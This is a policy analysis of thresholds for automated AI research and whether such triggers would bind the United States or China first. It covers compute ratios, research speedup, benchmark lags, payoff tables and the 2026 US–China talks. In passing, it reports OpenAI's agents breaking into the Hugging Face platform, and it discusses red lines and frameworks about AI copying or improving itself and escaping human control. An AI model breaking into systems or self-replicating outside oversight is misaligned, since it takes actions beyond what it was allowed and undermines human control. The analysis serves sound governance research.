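A controlled trial can estimate what AI adds to a single task. Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much researchers' productivity improves when they get a more capable model. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would show how well one replaces the other. That would be expensive, so they propose varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

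None of these methods recreates a company that never had AI. As staff reorganise their work around AI and lose practice at doing it themselves, a group made to work without AI will perform worse than the same people would have if AI had never arrived, which would make the measured speedup too high.

The baseline is even harder to define for a follower. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace of American research, and Chinese developers keep up by copying the results without automating anything. Compared with a world without AI assistance anywhere, Chinese progress has also doubled, so a twofold trigger would bind both states at almost the same time. Compared with a world in which only the Chinese developers lack AI assistance, Chinese progress is no faster, so the trigger would bind only the United States. "Without AI assistance" could mean either baseline, so an agreement would have to specify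 which.

A threshold can also avoid the problem by comparing progress with a fixed historical period. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, has used such a threshold, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This removes the need to estimate what would have happened without AI, but it is in effect a raw-pace threshold, because it also counts faster progress that has nothing to do with automation.

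### How a raw-pace trigger could bind China first

Some policy proposals already refer to raw pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and IFP asks whether pacing should apply to automated research "above a certain speed". Such limits are appealing if the worry is that society cannot keep up. But they could bind a follower before the leader, because a follower that is catching up is by definition moving faster.

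Suppose China's best models are eight months behind the American frontier at the start of a year and four months behind at the end. They have covered 16 months of frontier progress in 12 months, so their pace is 1.33 times that of the frontier. In general,

relative pace = 1 + months of lag closed ÷ months elapsed

A trigger at 1.3 times the frontier's usual pace would bind China but not the United States, even if Chinese developers had closed the gap solely by copying methods and training on the outputs of American models.

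American export policy could have the same effect. With fivefold yearly growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency, the capability-lag formula gives a lag of eight months at a compute ratio of 10 and four months at a ratio of 3. If the United States sold China enough chips to cut the ratio from 10 to 3 within a year, China could cross the threshold without automating any of its research.

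A higher threshold would reduce this risk. A follower that closed an eight-month gap in one year would have a pace of 1.67, still below two. The length of the measuring period also matters, because capabilities jump when developers release new models. If one release closed four months of the gap in a single quarter, the pace for that quarter would be 2.33. A longer period smooths out such jumps but delays detection of a real acceleration.

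If the rule applied to companies rather than countries, it would also bind newcomers. A company that went from 24 months behind the frontier to eight months behind in a year would have a pace of 2.33, whether it was American or Chinese. It would have to stop while the established leader could keep working. IFP wants pacing policies to avoid concentrating power in a small set of companies, but this version could concentrate it.

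Negotiators could prevent imitation from setting off the trigger by counting only gains beyond the best existing model anywhere. The trigger would then bind whichever state was advancing the frontier, currently the United States. A follower that had fully automated its research would be exempt as long as it stayed behind.

### Who would report the speedup?

A speedup trigger would depend on information that companies hold. They currently have reasons to advertise strong results to customers, investors and recruits. If a high speedup figure could stop their work, they would have a reason to understate it, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn. They could do this without inventing data, such as by classifying work as joint rather than automated, or by choosing a high estimate of what their staff could do without AI.

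Published metrics do not yet have agreed limits. Anthropic has reported on productivity, the role of AI in development and human oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed values at which those metrics would trigger limits. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The part of the bill that IFP quotes gives no numerical threshold either.

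Proposals for better information differ in how much they would require of companies. IFP wants developers to publish how fast their models are improving and how much algorithms, data and compute each contribute, but it opposes a legal duty to disclose this. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to give governments and auditors standardised reports, including how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and compare this with how American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that outside organisations survey staff under a common protocol, which would make results easier to compare across companies.

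These remedies are easier to apply within one country than between rivals. To verify a speedup, auditors would need to see a company's research plans, internal models and compute use, which are among its most valuable secrets. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect more information on Chinese laboratories, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept a secret American estimate as proof that China had crossed a threshold. If the agreement relied on voluntary publication, it would tend to first bind the country whose companies disclosed more, even if the other country's research had accelerated just as much.

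## Whom does a research-capability trigger bind first?

Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months on most independent tests, so a research-capability trigger would probably bind the United States first. But those tests mainly cover software, hacking, science and mathematics, and none measures whether a model can carry out an AI research project from start to finish. China could also be officially found to have crossed the threshold first even if the United States had crossed it earlier. Anyone can test a Chinese model whose parameters are public, while an American company can use a stronger system in its own research for months before outsiders see it.

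### Thresholds that already exist

The nearest precedents are in developers' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once its systems reach certain abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all had thresholds for AI research in their 2025 versions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two more after a workshop with 20 participants. Its contributors include researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University in China and at Redwood Research in the United States.

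| Source | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic | does all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | dramatically accelerates progress, to about twice the 2018–2024 average |
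| Google DeepMind | accelerates AI progress well beyond historical rates | does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Clymer and colleagues | would be a greater loss to the company than half of its engineers and researchers | can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help |

Companies revise these documents, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the table is a guide to possible wording, not current commitments.

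Several of the thresholds measure speed, so the missing baseline is a problem for them too. The clearest capability thresholds are Anthropic's first, which concerns the work of a new recruit, and Google DeepMind's second, which concerns the work of a team. They are far apart because a new recruit usually gets a question and a method from someone senior, whereas a team has to choose its own.

In an agreement between the two countries, Google DeepMind's condition about cost could apply differently to each. Chinese AI companies pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American ones do, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If each country compared AI systems with its own salaries, a Chinese developer would have to run the same system at roughly an eighth of the cost before it met the condition. A single dollar limit for both countries would avoid this.

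Clymer and colleagues describe their first threshold as the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", but it is lower than that suggests. Suppose the staff supply an amount of labour H, the agents supply A, and either kind of labour can replace the other. The company has H without the agents and H ÷ 2 + A without half its staff. Losing the agents is therefore worse than losing half the staff if A is more than half of H, so the agents can meet the threshold by supplying just over a third of all the labour. The threshold would be higher if people did essential work that the agents could not do, because losing half the staff would then do more damage.

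This threshold also depends on staff size. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, by Qian's account, so it might need only about a twentieth as much AI labour to reach the threshold. A small Chinese company could therefore reach it first, even with somewhat weaker models.

AI agents meet the second threshold if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must also be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. With Grok 4 as the frontier, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A Chinese system could therefore meet the definition even if no Chinese developer had enough chips to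 carry out the process. Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never reach this threshold, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

China's closest counterpart to the company frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. The laboratory's first test report under the framework covered "uncontrolled" AI research and found no model above the yellow line. A company could automate most of its research and still keep control of it, which this category would not cover.

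The same is true of a red line that Chinese and Western scientists endorsed in Beijing in 2024: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A company could comply by having someone approve each step. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear.

### What researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were split on red lines, defined in the study as limits that should set off a big response from developers or governments.

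Interviewees objected that a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement," is hard to measure. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Another objection was that a red line could block useful work if it came too early and achieve nothing if it came too late. One researcher at a leading company expected that AI might pass any threshold set now without much happening.

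Almost all of them favoured transparency, including mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Transparency would also help a government enforce a trigger, which it cannot do without knowing what companies have built, but reports alone would not oblige anyone to slow down.

The study is weak evidence of wider opinion. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people and learned little about views in China. One participant, a professor from China, said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies cared mainly about applications.

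### Set tasks and whole projects

The objection about precise thresholds applies to the best-known measure of AI autonomy, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so an agreement with a threshold of one month could not use this test without much longer tasks. Most of the current tasks are also software tasks whose results a program can check.

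PostTrainBench is closer to AI research. An agent gets a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve the model's scores on question-answering tests. Post-training is part of a developer's work, but the benchmark supplies both the goal and the measure of success.

An Anthropic experiment shows how hard it can be to separate set tasks from open-ended ones. AI agents and two human researchers worked for five to seven days on a safety problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. IFP calls this an open-ended project and reports that the agents improved performance by 97%, against 23% for the people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, classify it as a set task because software scored the results. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the agents had to think of their own hypotheses but didn't have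 to decide what would count as progress.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The successes that needed intervention would not count under a clause requiring research without human help. OpenAI's claim also rests on its own measurements.

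Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments, and open internet access. It could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

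The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, which scored two and one out of six overall. The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Those systems found many of the same faults as the authors, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the two questions, failed in much the same way.

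The experiment had only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result describes the systems of mid-2026. Still, it shows that a system can do very well at set tasks and fail at a project that includes them. A trigger based on set tasks would apply earlier than one based on whole projects, possibly long before AI systems could run a research programme.

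This kind of test could also supply the sealed projects that the first section's sample clause requires, because researchers keep writing new papers. Two projects would be too few, and even 20 would give only a rough measurement, because a system that could complete exactly half of all such projects would usually succeed on between 6 and 14 of the 20. At the budget used by Kirgis and colleagues, model use for 20 projects would cost $60,000. Finding suitable unpublished papers, and experts willing to spend days on each review, would be harder than covering that cost.

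Ordinary peer review would be easier to arrange but less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer could also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would give a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

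### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI places models and test questions on one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. A lead of 400 points over a question's difficulty means odds of success of ten to one:

odds of success = 10^((model's score − question's difficulty) ÷ 400)

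CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that DeepSeek's model gets right half the time. CAISI calculates how far the Chinese model lags by finding when American models reached the Chinese model's current score.

CAISI used the same method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a narrow estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a general one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer. The table adds figures from Epoch AI, METR and IFP.

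| Source | Models compared | Lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months | five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months | overall ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and closed models | 4–7 months | cyber |
| UK AISI | open-weight and closed models | 4–8 months | general, outside data |
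| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open-weight and closed models | 4 months | general |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average | general |
| METR, 2025 | DeepSeek models of mid-2025 and leading models of late 2024 | roughly 6 months | autonomous tasks |
| IFP | Chinese or open-weight models and the frontier | 8 months | historical trend |

The estimates differ partly because some measure the lag of open-weight models rather than comparing the two countries. Open-weight models can include American ones, such as Meta's Llama, and they exclude closed Chinese models. The estimates also cover different periods. UK AISI found a wider gap on cyber tasks, six to ten months, through most of 2025.

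The choice of tests matters even more. V4-Pro was about two months behind by the results DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4-Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its problems or solutions may end up in the model's training data. Some of the mathematics tests could hardly separate the two models, because both scored above 95%.

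Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the same contrast. At its release in July, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That would suggest a lag of a month or two. K3 also ranked third in the world on an Artificial Analysis index, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

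K3 did much worse when the American and British institutes tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the most capable models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did.

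Long exercises and private software tests are better guides to research ability than rankings or exam questions, since an automated researcher has to work for hours on unfamiliar code. Their results are mixed. GLM-5.2 trailed by only four months on cyber tasks, but on PortBench it scored 42%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. No test in the table measures the judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, which used only American models. If Chinese systems are weaker in judgement as well as in engineering, the lag for whole projects could be longer than eight months.

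The latest reports suggest the lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and forecasts a lag of up to nine months if restrictions on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers. The November rule on rented chips is too recent to have affected many finished models.

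### From capability lag to head start

As with compute, the head start depends on how fast the follower improves after the leader crosses the threshold, so it equals the measured lag only if both countries keep improving at the same steady pace.

A time-horizon threshold makes the calculation simple. If horizons double every d months in both countries and the American horizon is R times the Chinese one, then

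head start in months = d × log₂(R)

| American horizon ÷ Chinese horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |

IFP gives a doubling time of about seven months for horizons, while Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four. If horizons double every four months, a lag of eight months leaves the best Chinese model with a quarter of the American horizon. If Chinese horizons then doubled only every six months, China would need 12 months to reach a threshold that an American model had just crossed.

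The doubling time also affects when the trigger would first apply. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from spring 2026, American models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 if horizons doubled every four months and in spring 2028 if they doubled every seven. With an eight-month lag, Chinese models would reach it in early 2028 or at the end of 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI systems will automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. All these dates assume that progress on software tasks carries over to research, which the two rejected papers give some reason to doubt.

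The required success rate can also change who is bound first. K3 completed the 20-hour network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. If that exercise had been the test, a rule requiring one success in ten attempts would have covered both countries in July 2026, while a rule requiring five would have covered only the United States. Requiring a low success rate gives earlier warning, but one success in ten does not make a system a useful researcher.

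### Released models and internal ones

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the parameters and running the model on its own servers, which any government or well-equipped laboratory could do without Z.ai's cooperation. Outsiders depend on the companies for access to the closed American models, especially to versions without the safeguards that block some requests, and they cannot test systems they do not know exist.

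This matters most for research automation because companies use such systems internally first, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their advanced coding and research systems to themselves. Of the 20 who clearly answered a narrower question about models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The main reasons interviewees gave for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up scarce chips. Others thought companies would have to release their models to get revenue and investment.

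Suppose an American company reaches the threshold in month 0 but keeps its system internal for ten months, while a Chinese developer reaches it in month 8 and publishes the model's parameters immediately. If inspectors test only released models, they would record China as reaching the threshold two months before the United States, although it was eight months behind, and an individual trigger would bind China first. In general, the leader's official lead is its true lead minus however much longer it withholds its system than the follower does.

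The same delay makes the measured lags less certain, because they compare release dates. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. If an American developer held back a model for that long and a Chinese developer matched it eight months after release, with no delay of its own, the true lag would be 14 months. Delays on the Chinese side would shorten it. Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in and on whether a model shows its full ability.

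Chinese developers might stop publishing their models' parameters if an outside test could trigger obligations. Inspectors would then know as little about Chinese systems as about American ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a system internally. If both countries adopted that rule, the date of public release would no longer affect which country was officially bound first. Each government would still have to trust that the other's companies had declared all their systems.

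## Does each side gain by favouring a measure on which it lags?

Under an individual trigger, a state benefits most from the measure on which its rival is furthest ahead, because the rival then stops first and waits longest before the obligation binds both. For China, that measure is probably training compute. The reasoning changes if the trigger is joint, or if a government fears the technology as well as its rival. The two governments' statements and actions since 2024 only partly fit the simple version of this reasoning.

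### Three head starts compared

The table collects the American head starts from the previous sections.

| Measure | American head start | Main assumption | How China could come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 17 months (8 to 34) | compute ratio of 10 (3 to 100) | a rule that adds a teacher model's compute to its student's |
| Research speedup | 7 to 8 months, or 15 and more | equal benefit from AI, or scarce chips that hold back Chinese experiments | a rule that measures raw pace |
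| Research capability | 4 to 8 months | both countries keep improving steadily | a rule that covers only released models |

China would gain less than its head start of about 17 months under a compute trigger, because Chinese developers would need about eight of those months to catch up. If the trigger halted American progress, China would end up about nine months ahead. A capability trigger would leave the two countries level, since the obligation would apply to China on the day it caught up. A speedup trigger is a gamble for China, since it might bind Chinese developers within eight months or never, depending on how much a shortage of chips held them back. A cautious Chinese government should therefore favour a compute trigger, because the gap in compute is large and outsiders can estimate it.

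An American government that cared only about its lead should prefer no trigger. If it had to accept one, it should want the capability trigger, which has the shortest head start, or a measure on which China could come first, such as raw pace, capability per operation or the publication of parameters. China could lead on capability per operation because DeepSeek comes close to American results with much less training compute. A rule that applied whenever a developer published the parameters of a sufficiently capable model would mostly bind Chinese companies, because the leading American ones keep their best models closed.

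The tighter the United States makes its export controls, the more it would lose from an individual compute trigger. At a compute ratio of 3, the head start is eight months and the capability lag is four months, so the trigger would leave China four months ahead. At a ratio of 100, the head start is 34 months and the lag is 16 months, so China would end up 18 months ahead.

### What each state would win or lose

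The next table scores five possible outcomes of a scenario in which the United States reaches the threshold eight months before China and the obligation is a complete, open-ended halt. The scores describe the position two years later. A state gets one point for each month it is ahead and loses one for each month it is behind. A state that fears the technology also loses a point for each month of progress that anyone has made beyond the threshold. The weights are invented. The fourth row reuses the previous section's example of an American company that keeps its system internal for ten months.

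| Outcome | US lead in months | Progress beyond the threshold | US score, no fear | China's score, no fear | US score, with fear | China's score, with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 8 | 24 | 8 | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| Individual, compute | −9 | 9 | −9 | 9 | −18 | 0 |
| Individual, capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual, released models only | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
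| Joint | 8 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |

Without fear, the two scores in each row add up to zero. Any trigger that one state prefers to the present situation makes the other worse off, so they have nothing to agree on. The simple prediction describes this case well, since China wants the compute trigger and the United States wants to test only released models.

When fear is included, both states prefer either the joint trigger or the individual capability trigger to no trigger. The United States would accept the capability trigger even though it would have to stop first and would lose its whole lead. It still narrowly rejects the individual compute trigger. Both states now want an agreement but disagree about which one to make.

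Let f represent a state's fear of progress beyond the threshold, measured as the number of points it loses for each month of that progress. The United States scores 8 − 24f without a trigger and zero under the individual capability trigger, so it should accept that trigger if f is more than a third. It should accept the individual compute trigger only if f is more than about 1.1.

China's choice depends on whether it expects to catch up. If it expects to stay eight months behind, even a little fear makes a joint halt better than no agreement. If it expects to draw level within the two years, it would lose eight months of progress under a joint halt, and it too would need an f above a third to prefer one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China has more reason to resist a joint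 halt than the table implies.

The table also treats American and Chinese systems as equally frightening, but a government may worry mainly about the other side's. Under the individual compute trigger, China makes all the progress beyond the threshold. So if each government feared only the other's systems, Beijing would keep its full nine points and Washington would still lose 18.

### A joint freeze on compute

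The choice of measure hardly affects the final lead under a complete joint halt, but it matters a great deal if the agreement freezes only what it measures. If both countries had to keep their largest training runs at their present size, and American runs were ten times as large as Chinese ones, Chinese developers could match American models only through better methods. Growth in compute would drop out of the capability-lag formula, and with efficiency improving sixfold a year, the lag would rise from eight months to about 15.

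Both preferences would then reverse. The United States would want to freeze compute, where its advantage is largest, and China would want to freeze capability or have no freeze at all. China could see a joint compute freeze as making export controls permanent with its own consent. A Chinese negotiator who welcomed an individual compute trigger might therefore reject a joint one with the same threshold. Readers can infer little about a government's preference from its public statements about "limits on compute" unless it also says whom the limits would bind.

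### Geneva, 2024

The first official talks gave little sign that China wanted to use a limit against the leader. The Los Angeles Times described them in May 2026, based on interviews with four attendees. Xi and President Biden discussed AI near San Francisco in 2023, and in 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland hoping to discuss the dangers of runaway AI. The Chinese side dismissed those dangers as academic and turned to export controls.

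Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". If each side favours a measure on which it lags, they should have asked which limit would trap the Americans. Sullivan's remark suggests, though it does not prove, that they expected any limit from Washington to be joint or aimed at China. Getting the export controls lifted would also have helped China more directly than a trigger, because it would have reduced the compute ratio without obliging China to do anything in return. Sullivan gives only the American side, and the published account of the talks comes from unnamed participants.

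In Peru in November 2024, the two governments did reach one agreement that year, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That rule binds both sides at once, whoever leads, so they had no measure to argue over.

The Los Angeles Times describes another way to gain from being behind. In earlier negotiations, including those on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, says that leaders of China's top AI laboratories openly complain about their shortage of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. Such complaints could support a demand for easier terms, but they also match the independent estimates of China's compute, so they may not be a tactic.

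### The arguments of September 2026

Chinese statements became more specific before the Washington summit of September 2026. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as Beijing's terms for talks, set two conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the first was to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States should prove any rules would work equally well against its own companies, including through outside audits. The post also raised the possibility of jointly testing "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm".

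The second condition fits the simple prediction, since it puts American companies first. The suggestion of joint testing does not, because testing measures capability, where the American head start is shortest, rather than compute. One possible reason is that counting compute would mean counting chips, and Beijing is unlikely to want to give Washington an inventory that could help it enforce export controls. This is an inference, as the quoted parts of the post do not mention compute thresholds.

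Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, argued the same month for graded responses rather than one fixed line. A follower that wanted to exploit its head start should prefer a single line that triggers a severe obligation. Suppose the first grade only halves a country's pace of progress. With an eight-month head start, the American lead would shrink to four months instead of disappearing. With the 17-month head start of a compute trigger, China would draw roughly level instead of pulling nine months ahead. Graded responses therefore make the choice of measure less important. Liu may have had other reasons for preferring them, such as doubt that anyone can define one correct line, and he does not speak for the government.

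On the American side, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for both slower development and chip controls. The capability-lag formula shows why this combination would appeal to the leader. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, raising the compute ratio from 10 to 100 would lengthen the Chinese lag from eight months to 16. American companies could then stop for eight months and still be eight months ahead. However, a ratio of 100 is years away, and the calculation leaves out anything Chinese developers might learn from the halted models.

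Chinese state media saw the appeals for a slowdown as a way to keep China behind. China Daily called those by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If China had expected the Americans to slow down alone, it would have had reason to encourage them. The hostility makes more sense as a response to the whole package, which would combine a slowdown with technological barriers and rules written by American companies.

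### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

American policy mostly fits the prediction that the leader will avoid a trigger. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to establish American practices and then spread them to the rest of the world. A leading country with this view can accept rules that bind both countries, but has no reason to accept one that binds only itself.

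The dialogue that came out of the September summit is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires either country to slow down. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

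In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such tests measure capability, and a capability-based trigger would burden the United States least of the three. But sharing methods falls well short of agreeing on a threshold, and a government might favour tests simply because its own agencies already run them.

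Trump and Xi kept to their different positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails". Bessent described one concrete result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. As in Peru, the two governments agreed on a rule that applies equally to both and does not restrict their race to develop AI.

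Some American conduct contradicts the prediction. A government that wanted to bind China first would start by restricting open-weight models, whose parameters are published. The Trump administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, but American technology companies objected and it exempted such models from its voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration did keep two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. Domestic pressure and fear of particular models explain these decisions better than any calculation about China.

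The first threshold that the two governments negotiate may be the one for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that they would have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to report. One likely case is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Judging by the public record of 2026, the United States would probably have had to report first, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Sending a message is such a small burden that having to do it first hardly matters, which may be why the two sides could accept the obligation.

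### Does Beijing fear the technology?

The payoff table depends on fear of AI, and the evidence for that fear in China is stronger than it was in 2024. That year, a safety framework overseen by China's internet regulator did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

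However, the *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Official policy combines the two aims. A foreign ministry spokesman, replying to the American warnings in September, called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said China gave equal weight to development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China's f in the table is probably above zero, but such statements don't show whether it exceeds a third.

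Some of China's fear is specifically about American systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That fear would give Beijing a reason to favour a trigger that stopped American developers early. It might also make Beijing willing to accept a joint halt if that were the only way to stop them.

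### Companies with interests of their own

Companies and political leaders in the same country can want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call for pacing, while the president promised not to slow down. A company at the frontier might welcome a joint halt that protected its lead over every rival, including American ones. China Daily made this point when it compared the companies' proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A smaller American developer that had not reached the threshold would have the same complaint as a Chinese one.

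US officials also disagree about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales and Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell only older chips and could accept selling none. Officials who favour strict controls have the strongest reason to oppose an individual compute trigger, because the controls would make it more burdensome for the United States. Exporters have less reason to oppose one.

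Beijing appears to put a domestic chip industry ahead of its developers' immediate needs. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for the H200, although licences allowed it to buy them. But China also wants to stop further export controls. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called ending the "spiral of additional export controls" very important for China.

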